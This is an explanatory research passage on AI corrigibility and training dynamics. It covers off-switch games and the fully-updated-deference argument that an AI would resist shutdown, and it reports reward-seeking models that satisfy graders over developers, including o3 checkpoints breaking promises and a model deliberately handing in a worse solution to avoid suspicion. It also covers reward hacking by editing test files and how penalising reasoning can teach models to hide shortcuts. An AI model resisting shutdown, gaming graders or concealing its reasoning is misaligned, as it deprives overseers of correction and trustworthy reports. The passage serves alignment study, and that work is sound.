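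Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model is wrong. The robot computes the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that would make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, a robot using this estimate will obey if any weights would make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys everything for the first ten rounds and checks how often its estimate from each order alone agrees with that order. If the two often disagree, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test detects a missing feature only if its absence makes orders look senseless, so it may miss one that is correlated with the features the robot does have.

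A robot also loses more by accepting shutdown when the game has several rounds. In a game with one round, it gives up a single action. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that a robot with later rounds ahead also gives up the chance to act and learn in them.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into a general argument against relying on uncertainty to keep an AI system correctable, known as the problem of fully updated deference. It goes as follows:

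1. The system is unsure which of several goals is the right one, and it treats people's behaviour as evidence.
2. People left to themselves would serve the right goal fairly well. If the system had to choose between acting on a guess and letting people shut it down, it would accept shutdown.
3. It has a further option, which is to keep running, observe and question people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the goal itself.
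4. It is better than people at achieving goals, so this option beats shutdown whichever goal turns out to be right.
5. Once it has learned all it can, a protest or a hand reaching for the switch tells it nothing new, and it has no further reason to defer.
6. It can foresee this now. A shutdown today would stop it from ever carrying out the plan, so it resists shutdown today.

Suppose a system knows that one of two equally likely goals is right, and its best plan for either goal scores 100 by that goal and 0 by the other. If it guesses, it scores 50 on average. If people would score 60 by the right goal after shutting it down, the system prefers shutdown. But if it can find out which goal is right by giving up 5 points, it would score 95 by staying on, so it will resist shutdown.

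The sixth step is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which implies that a learner expecting to favour the first goal tomorrow should favour it today. The system doesn't need to know which goal it will settle on, because it will want to be running when it settles on either one. It can therefore be completely unsure what people will say and still be sure that it doesn't want them to switch it off.

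If one of the candidate goals is what people want, resisting shutdown may even serve them. Yudkowsky worries that all the candidates may be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its programmers try to shut it down and point out that it still doesn't know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and has no further use for people. The system was uncertain about the colour and eager to learn it, but that was the wrong thing to be learning. It would also resist any change to its rule for learning goals, just as a system with a fixed goal would resist a change to that goal.

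Making the goal impossible to learn from people's behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because the second step would fail too and the system would have no reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

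### Replies to the argument

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, objected that "keep running and observe" is itself an action that people might not want, since the system might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the system is certain that people would allow it to continue, it should announce its plan and wait, as in the original game. He also argued that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero.

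Yudkowsky replied that the system will stop looking for evidence, even if it is still uncertain, when it expects more evidence to be worth less than what it must give up to get it. It will then act on the average of the goals it still considers possible, which may be far from what people value. Russell countered that if the designers ruled out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This holds if the 0.1% measures how much people lose when the system pursues the slightly wrong goal. But two goals may agree about almost every situation people have encountered and still recommend very different futures, so a small difference measured that way doesn't guarantee a small loss. According to the article on Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of what people want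 that no evidence would correct.

Ivan Vendrov has defended uncertainty about goals by separating the two problems. Suppose the designers gave the true goal some positive probability. If the system's beliefs are accurate and it expects shutdown to be bad for people, then shutdown probably is bad for people, and there is nothing wrong with its resistance. If its beliefs are inaccurate, the fault lies in the beliefs, and an error in a system's code could defeat almost any approach to safety. Vendrov does think it is hard in practice to keep the beliefs accurate, because developers tend to select systems more for capability than for calibration.

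In a comment on this defence, Paul Christiano accepts much of the analysis but not the conclusion. Many researchers wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case they misspecified how a system should learn people's values, and the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't provide one. Once the system has seen all the evidence, its behaviour is only as good as its learning procedure, which is what they were unsure about. Setting aside the possibility of a mistaken prior therefore removes the reason for wanting an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the same requirement, that a first version of a system should accept redirection even if its code contains errors.

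Christiano allows that uncertainty might still help if systems remain far from having learned all they can, or if research on human thinking keeps improving the learning procedure fast enough. The first condition holds for near-term systems. The payments assistant has much left to learn about the manager, and it usually learns something from a rejection. But the problem can arise before a system has learned everything. The hotel assistant stopped deferring at an error rate of just over 1%, while it still saw a 10% chance that the user didn't want the room.

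### Predicting that people want the button to work

Christiano bases obedience on a different prediction. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he considers agents, such as approval-directed agents, that act on their overseer's present preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. Such an agent stops when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to stop, even if it learns nothing from the press about whether its plan was good.

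The payments assistant could be 99.9% sure that a payment is sound and also 99.9% sure that the manager wants rejections to take effect. In the off-switch game, its confidence in the payment weakens its reason to wait. Christiano's agent has enough reason to obey a rejection because it predicts that the manager wants rejections to take effect, however sure it is about the payment. An agent like this becomes more obedient as it gets better at predicting its teacher.

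The second forecast should also be easier to get right. Christiano argues that an agent needs only a crude model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Judging whether a plan deceives someone is simpler than inventing the plan, so an agent that can invent the plan should also be able to judge it. Developers would also see such failures in weak systems, long before they built powerful ones.

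Christiano adds that such an agent should tend to correct its own errors. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like it to know them better. It should therefore help the overseer correct it, and build successors that do the same. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that agents that start out close enough to corrigible will become more so. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only because it serves its long-term goals has a reason to resist if those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's.

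Yudkowsky has questioned whether these predictions are easy in general or only seem easy to people, who share a great deal of background. He also expects that a system which seemed corrigible while it was weak might reinterpret the principle as it became more intelligent. Christiano disagrees, expecting the principle to shape the agent's reasoning throughout rather than act as a rule that the agent might one day reconsider. But he grants that corrigibility learned through training may fail in situations unlike those the agent trained on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds it plausible that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown would make corrigibility stable, but similarly leaves open whether the result would carry over to new situations.

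### Goals that accept updates

Designers could also write acceptance of correction into the goal itself, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's forecast of what people want. An early proposal was to give the agent the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. The agent would then have no reason to resist, but it might benefit from deceiving itself into high expectations just before a shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a method that avoids this problem and can convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The method treats a shutdown as an update that makes shutting down the agent's new goal.

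The method starts, surprisingly, by letting the agent reject any update for free. An agent with this option has no reason to spend effort on hiding information or disabling a switch. For each action, the designers then estimate how well the agent would do by its original goal if it took the action and rejected all updates. This estimate becomes the agent's reward for the action, whether or not it actually rejects updates, and it receives a small bonus δ for accepting them:

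reward(action, accept or reject) = *Q*(action, reject) + δ if it accepts.

*Q* is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal. The agent maximizes only the immediate reward, because *Q* already includes future reward.

Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 if it finishes, and there is a 50% chance that someone will ask it to stop. The agent can disable the switch, but it loses 1 by doing so. The bonus is 0.1.

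| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept stop requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, reject stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept stop requests | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the agent ignores stop requests if it can and otherwise disables the switch. After the transformation, its best choice is to do the task and stop if someone asks. Even if it knows a stop request is coming, this no longer affects its choice, because the reward is calculated throughout as if the request had no effect. For the same reason, the agent has no motive to provoke a request, apart from the tiny bonus for being willing to accept one.

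Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper updates, and that until an update arrives the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof covers goals that don't value preventing updates for its own sake, and it assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions the same way whichever goal the agent has. For agents that build other agents, an extension requires each new agent to accept updates too.

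Two experiments in small simulated grids support the theory. In the first, the agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down on the way to its destination. Some tiles sent legitimate shutdown commands and others sent illegitimate ones, and the agent could press buttons to disable either kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate kind. Ordinary agents almost never did this, and neither did agents that received an extra reward for being updated or had to accept every legitimate update. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it stop picking unripe fruit. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for being updated also worked fairly well, though agents with that reward sometimes passed up ripe fruit next to them to get updated.

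Nobody has shown that the method works in a language model, where developers have to train the model towards a goal because they can't write it down. The method also needs a real channel through which the agent could reject updates, and other ways of blocking them must leave the agent worse off. Otherwise, the agent would be indifferent between sabotaging updates and leaving them alone.

Others give deference priority instead of making the agent indifferent to correction. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* splits the agent's goal into five parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The parts are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Such an agent would wait even if it were 99.9% sure of its action, whereas in the off-switch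 game its confidence and the person's errors could lead it to act without waiting. Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to compare only plans that keep them running for the same length of time, so that they have no preference about when they stop. Hudson objects that such an agent may base its choices on what would happen in very unlikely cases, such as still running long after it was almost certain to be shut down.

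All these designs concern what an agent does once a correction arrives, and Hudson's relies on the original goal for keeping people informed enough to send one. An assistant with a transformed goal would stop a payment as soon as the manager rejected it. But a manager who can't see that the account number has changed won't reject the payment, and the assistant will send the money.

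## What training can still correct when the learner anticipates the grader

A developer can retrain an assistant whether or not it accepts correction. An answer that the learner predicted with certainty gives it no information, but training on that answer can still change the learner. Whether it does depends on which outputs the learner gives the grader to score.

### How a score changes a model

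GRPO, the training procedure that CToM builds on, scores each attempt at a task against the average of its group. Zeng and colleagues write the comparison as

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε).

Rᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, R̄ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, Âᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

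Suppose the payments assistant writes eight drafts of a payment request, and each draft scores 1 if the manager approves it and 0 if not. If the manager approves all eight, the average is 1 and every draft gets an advantage of 0, so none is favoured over the others. If the manager rejects one, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each approved draft gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.331, or about +0.38, and the rejected one gets −0.875/0.331, or about −2.65.

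| Drafts approved, out of eight | Advantage of each approved draft | Advantage of each rejected draft |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | none approved | 0 |

The assistant's forecast appears nowhere in the formula. If it was certain that the manager would reject a particular draft, the rejection tells it nothing, but the draft still gets −2.65. (GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The parameters may therefore shift slightly even when all eight drafts pass, but not because of the manager's answers.)

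Groups in which every draft gets the same score become common as a model improves. If each draft independently has a probability *p* of approval, all eight get the same score with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, 66% at *p* = 0.95 and 92% at *p* = 0.99. A single rejection in a group still has a large effect, because dividing by σ gives it a normalized score of −2.65 however rare rejections have become.

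Predicting the grader reduces the contrast between scores only if the learner uses its predictions to choose what to submit. Suppose two assistants both predict the manager perfectly. The first submits whatever it drafts, and half of its drafts are bad. Nearly every group of eight then contains both approvals and rejections, so the assistant keeps improving even though it predicted every one of them. The second discards any draft it expects the manager to reject. All eight of its submissions are approved every time, so the scores no longer change it.

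If the manager is always right, this does no harm, because the approved drafts need no correction. But the manager's screen doesn't show account numbers. Suppose the assistant writes eight drafts about a false invoice, and the manager rejects the five that mention a changed account number and approves the three that don't. Each rejected draft gets −0.77 and each approved one gets +1.29, so training teaches the assistant to leave the change out. Once every draft leaves it out, the scores can't undo this. A new manager might reward a draft that mentioned the change, but the assistant would no longer produce one.

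### Traits that spread without a reward

Scores also change features of the outputs that the grader ignores. Suppose the manager approves seven of eight drafts, and only four drafts, all of them approved, open with a greeting. The drafts with a greeting have an average advantage of +0.38 and the others have an average of −0.38, so this round of training makes greetings more likely even though the manager doesn't care about them. Such coincidences cancel out over many rounds. But if the assistant tends to check its figures more carefully when it writes politely, greetings have a real connection to approval and will become more common.

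*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation says that the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In training, the score takes the place of reproductive success. In the paper's simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still rose when it was positively correlated with quality, and fell when the correlation was negative. The level of a trait cannot change if no output displays it.

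Reasoning about the grader can spread in the same way, even if no grader rewards it directly, as long as attempts that include it tend to score better. Training also can't remove a trait that no scored output displays. If a learner withholds a behaviour whenever it expects a grader to object, the scores can't reduce the tendency behind it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It is meant to give researchers something to measure, since arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative.

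### Two models with the same scores

An assistant whose drafts always pass may be following its developers' intentions or its grader's preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that training may be unable to tell which. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The argument has four steps:

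1. Scores affect a model only through the outputs it produces in training.
2. On the training tasks, the grader rewards what the developers intend.
3. A reward-seeking model predicts the grader correctly and acts on the prediction.
4. It therefore produces the same outputs as a model that follows the developers' intentions and gets the same scores, so training favours neither.

ARC's human simulator raises the same difficulty for a system that answers questions. The two models would behave differently when there is no grader, or when the grader can no longer affect any outcome the model pursues. They would also behave differently when the grader rewards something the developers don't want, and in those cases training would favour the reward-seeking model.

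Developers who catch a model misbehaving can train against the behaviour, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders object to it in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary support from their earlier work on training models not to scheme. That training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

The argument doesn't require a model to value approval for its own sake. A model might please its grader only to avoid modification, so that it can pursue some other goal later, and it would get the same scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several possible goals that training may reinforce because they apply in every context. It also suggests that a hidden long-term goal may fade, because the model has to keep checking whether pleasing the grader still serves that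 goal, and training never requires this extra reasoning.

### Where the argument can fail

Training can still favour a model that does what its developers intend over a reward-seeking model if the reward-seeking model's prediction error is larger than the grader's teacher error. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong output on 2% of tasks. A model that always does what its developers intend is rewarded on 98% of tasks. A reward-seeking model is rewarded on all of them if it never misjudges the grader, but on only 95% if it misjudges the grader one time in twenty. But prediction error tends to shrink during training, because each wrong prediction lowers the score, and nothing in the process makes the grader more accurate. Højmark and colleagues note that current models do misjudge graders, and they also expect further training to reduce these mistakes.

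A model may also have formed good habits before it could anticipate graders. If those habits already earn full marks, reasoning about the grader brings no advantage, and training leaves such reasoning as rare as it was. If it does bring an advantage, its initial rarity gives only limited protection. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues use, the odds of a tendency grow by a factor of e^(β*d*), where *d* is its advantage in reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. A tendency present in one attempt in 100 reaches half of all attempts when β*d* is about 4.6. If it starts a hundred times rarer, in one attempt in 10,000, β*d* only has to double, to about 9.2.

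Current models may already reason about graders when reinforcement learning begins. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes earlier stages of training in which models learn from complete written examples of reasoning. If some of these examples discuss a grader, a model can pick up the habit before it receives its first score.

In training by imitation, the model doesn't have to produce the right behaviour itself. An assistant that never mentions a changed account number can still learn to do so from an example. Unlike in GRPO, the model's forecast matters, because developers usually measure the error on an example by its surprisal, or how unlikely the model found it. Imitation therefore changes the model most where it would have done something else.

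An example shows a model what to do but not why, so a reward-seeking model might treat it as a sample of what graders like. Højmark and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to imitate examples of behaviour that pleases users. The training moved the model towards siding with users, but in three of four later tests it still slightly favoured the grader when the grader's and users' preferences conflicted. The researchers think that more varied examples might have moved it further.

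Training on more varied tasks is the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. In a well-known case, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Putting the coin in different places would have exposed the mistake. Varied tasks don't fix a model that pursues the reward itself, because reaching the coin earns the reward wherever the coin is.

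Variety may even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets practice in 100 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it gets practice in ten. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward, gets practice in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, finds this effect in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training made reward-seeking reasoning dominant however rare it was at the start. Developers already train on very varied tasks, and Lambert puts the number of environments at about a million.

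However, doing what the developers intend is as general a strategy as predicting the grader. Varied training environments favour both strategies over narrow habits, but variety alone doesn't favour one over the other. Grading mistakes favour predicting the grader. A million environments with carelessly written graders would reward a model for learning what graders wrongly accept. If those graders also differed in ways that were hard to foresee, the model would make more wrong predictions and lose some of that advantage.

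### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If scores can't separate the two models, researchers can sometimes tell them apart by what they write, because some models write openly about their graders. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader. They also cite an Anthropic report about a model that had obtained a task's correct answers without permission. It handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

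Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers doesn't solve this, since the model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its choice alone would have suggested that it put users first.

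Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on documents that treated an invented fact as true. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 of these documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One set described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with a certain style of quotation marks. The documents described only what graders and other parties prefer, not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't learn the behaviour by copying it.

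A single belief would be hard to interpret. A model that learns of the grader's taste in quotation marks might assume that users share it, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore gave each model a second belief, that some other party wanted the opposite. This party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that shouldn't matter much, an invented EU law. Another copy of the model learned the same preferences the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

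gap = R(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't)

Here *f* is a feature of the output and R is the rate at which it appears. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and the users disagreed about how to build lists in Python.

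They then studied honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish its programming task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers did this with two checkpoints of o3, one saved early in its training run and one saved late in the same run.

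| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. When the model believed that the grader wanted honesty, its rate of broken promises fell from 24% at the early checkpoint to 9% at the late one. A developer who saw only that drop might have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

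The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. At the early checkpoint, both beliefs lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The late checkpoint also had the larger gap in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

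Results were similar for choices of programming style, which have no right answer. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever party the grader conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found that these explanations didn't adequately account for the change.

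They also tested models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately, since a model might skip difficult tests out of habit without any beliefs about its grader, and a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects its grader to reward that. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on the choice between ways of building lists rose from 33 points to 86. That choice was unrelated to the exploit, so the model seems to have learned something broader than editing test files. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that Kimi K2.5 learned reward hacking less strongly.

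### How far the results reach

All the o3 checkpoints came from a run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training, so the figures don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. They also cover only one run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple programming tasks. The models didn't always recall the invented facts while working, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, that could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but it couldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints given the same documents.

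A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a small gap on a new model might mean only that the beliefs hadn't taken hold. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect didn't appear, perhaps because such training doesn't always increase reward-seeking, or perhaps because the documents worked less well on Olmo. Either way, the o3 result alone can't show that the effect is general.

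Newer models also appear to keep track of their graders during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model earn some of its reward. Neither finding shows that either model would side with a grader against its developers.

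### Penalising what a model writes

Developers could try to train away such reasoning, or reasoning that mentions a forbidden shortcut such as editing the test files, by having the grader penalize it. But this can teach the model to stop mentioning the shortcut while still using it.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group take the shortcut, seven say so in their reasoning and score 0, and one says nothing and scores 1. The silent attempt gets +2.65 and the open ones get −0.38. If the model initially keeps quiet about one shortcut in ten, more than half of such groups will contain at least one silent attempt. The scoring reinforces silence even if the model neither foresees the penalty nor decides to hide anything.

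An attempt that avoids the shortcut also escapes the penalty, so the penalty partly encourages honest work. How much it does so depends on how often the model already works honestly and whether the shortcut earns a better score for the final answer. If honest attempts are rare or score badly, the model learns to hide shortcuts more easily than to avoid them, and developers have less evidence of the shortcuts that remain.

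## Ways to keep the teacher's answers informative

Penalising a model's written reasoning can hide its shortcuts. A developer can instead check the model's work at times it can't predict, to learn how it behaves when it predicts that its work won't be checked.

### Random checks on recorded predictions

Paul Christiano's proposal for doing this, counterfactual oversight, lets a system act on predicted answers while a person supplies a few real ones. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a procedure for every decision that calls for a person's judgement:

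1. A random draw, with a chance of perhaps 0.001%, decides whether a person will really review the case.
2. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the person would say if they reviewed the case.
3. It acts on the prediction as if the person had said it.
4. If the person does review the case, their answer shows whether the prediction was right and helps train later ones. It can arrive long after the action.

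The learner must not know or be able to predict which cases will be drawn for checking. It then can't tell the checked cases from the rest, so it can't save its good behaviour for the checks. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the draw takes place after the learner has decided. If the manager reviews payments only on Mondays and the payments assistant knows this, the assistant can behave well only on Mondays.

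Random checks also reveal errors that a learner would miss if it asked only when unsure. The assistant that expected 0.5% rejections when the true rate was 5% would expect one or two rejections in 300 checks and get about 15. Sporring's general reason for checking at random is that the cases people happen to label may not represent the cases that matter. He adds that removing this bias doesn't always produce a better trained model. Random checks are therefore a good way to measure a learner's errors but not always the quickest way to correct them, since most checks fall on routine cases.

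The learner also needs a reason to record its honest forecast. Let *q* be the probability of approval that it records, and let *a* be 1 if the manager approves and 0 if not. The Brier score is a penalty of (*q* − *a*)². If the learner really gives approval a probability of *p*, it expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only (*q* − *p*)² depends on what the learner records, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the learner does best by recording its honest forecast. At *p* = 0.8, recording 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, and recording 0.95 gives 0.1825. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when the honest forecast gives the best expected score. The surprisal of the answer is also a proper rule. The plain distance between *q* and *a* is not proper, because at *p* = 0.8 its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which is smallest when the learner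 records 1.

If the manager checks every payment with the same probability, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion and the honest forecast is still best. But if the manager checks only payments with a forecast below 0.9, a learner whose honest forecast is 0.8 can escape the penalty by recording 0.9.

The Brier score also rewards a learner for making its teacher predictable, because the expected penalty for an honest forecast, *p*(1 − *p*), falls as *p* approaches 1. Suppose the assistant can raise the chance of approval from 0.8 to 0.99 by leaving an account number out of its summary. This lowers its expected penalty from 0.16 to about 0.01. Developers can avoid this by applying the score only to a separate predictor that cannot influence what the manager sees.

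The more checks the manager makes without disagreeing with the assistant's prediction, the lower the developer can bound the disagreement rate. If the manager disagrees on a fraction *d* of payments, the chance of no disagreement in 300 independent random checks is (1 − *d*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at *d* = 1%. After 300 checks without a disagreement, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a disagreement.

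The bound covers only cases like those checked. If one invoice in 10,000 is of a new kind, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one. The bound also doesn't cover next year's invoices if suppliers or fraudsters change their methods, so the checks have to continue. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, 300 checks would take 30 million decisions. He suggests sharing the answers among many similar systems. He argues against reducing the rate to zero because the predictor needs some real answers to learn from, and a person who hardly ever reviews anything may forget how.

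Christiano observes that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the person would have made too. Random checks catch wrong predictions but not the manager's mistakes. Checking 3% of payments also means the other 97% go out unreviewed, so a payment that could ruin the company still needs a lock.

### Hiding or varying who the judge is

A learner that doesn't know who will judge its work can't tailor the work to that person. Suppose one manager always catches duplicate invoices but misses changed account numbers, and another does the reverse. An assistant that knows who is on duty could learn to get every faulty invoice through by sending it to the manager who will miss it. If the company picks the manager at random after the assistant submits the invoice, each faulty invoice has an even chance of being caught.

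Neither manager has become more accurate, and a fault that both miss still gets through. The assistant's predictions have become worse, by design, because it can no longer exploit the differences between the managers.

Removing a person's name from a prompt may not hide who they are, because a model may also find the name in e-mail addresses, memory files, the settings of their programming tools or the name of the folder it is working in. The exact e-mail address can also matter. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the address that Amanda Askell has published, it was 11 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious than with ordinary users. With an address they constructed from her name and employer, the difference was 3.3 points.

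A person's way of writing can also reveal who they are. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models inferred patients' ethnicity from language alone and applied different standards to patients of different ethnicities with the same symptoms when recommending whether to seek medical help. A developer could have another program rewrite each request in a neutral style, but this might remove details that the answer depends on.

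Testers can vary the judge's identity instead of hiding it, while keeping everything else the same. Any systematic difference in the answers shows that the model is responding to the identity. Zhong and colleagues point out that alignment tests often use invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that depends on recognising a real person. Including real people makes the test more realistic but larger. With 280 identities and 100 items, a single task takes at least 28,000 responses.

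Hiding identity also removes information that a model can use legitimately. A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same test result, and managers may have different spending limits. The method therefore suits grading and testing better than everyday use.

### Asking for corrections and reasons

The assistant may be able to predict a verdict but not the comment that comes with it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much difference such comments can make. Their learner tries an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees the numerical reward it is meant to maximise. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that don't fit the feedback.

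In the main example, the learner has to find a hidden sequence of *L* correct steps, with *S* options for each step. The same calculation applies to a payment form with four fields and ten possible entries for each. The table shows how the difficulty of learning grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Four fields, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is correct | *S*^*L* | 10,000 |
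| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 40 |
| The correction for the first wrong step | *L* | 4 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

If the manager says only whether the whole form is correct, the learner may have to try every combination of entries. If the manager points out the first wrong field, the learner can try entries one field at a time. If the manager also gives the correct entry for that field, the learner needs about one attempt per field.

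Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the reward for each new attempt is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. They prove that, by this measure, learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, which a reply like "Thanks, noted" does not.

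The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner can interpret the feedback, and that the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well on average as any other. A manager who makes random mistakes can satisfy the last condition, but one who consistently changes a supplier's new account number back to an old one does not. More detailed feedback from that second manager would only teach the assistant the mistake faster.

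Xu and colleagues also used this theory to build an algorithm in which a language model generates several hypotheses and looks for an action that is best under all of them. It scored higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. Both methods received feedback in words, so the experiments support the algorithm but don't test whether such feedback is better than a verdict.

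Reasons can also help someone catch a teacher's error. Suppose the manager writes "approved, the account matches our records". Anyone who can see the records can check this, whereas a click on "approve" gives them nothing to check. But people may give reasons that had little to do with their decision. The AI judges did this when a date swayed them and they left it out of their reasons.

A correction also shows less about what the teacher left unchanged. Sporring distinguishes between seeing an item, paying attention to it, noticing an error in it and marking the error. If the manager corrects the amount but not the account number, the assistant can't conclude that the account number is right, because the manager may not have looked at it.

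The word-labelling study found that detailed answers take more time, so a company could ask for a reason only in the random checks, where each answer represents many others.

### Giving the teacher more to go on

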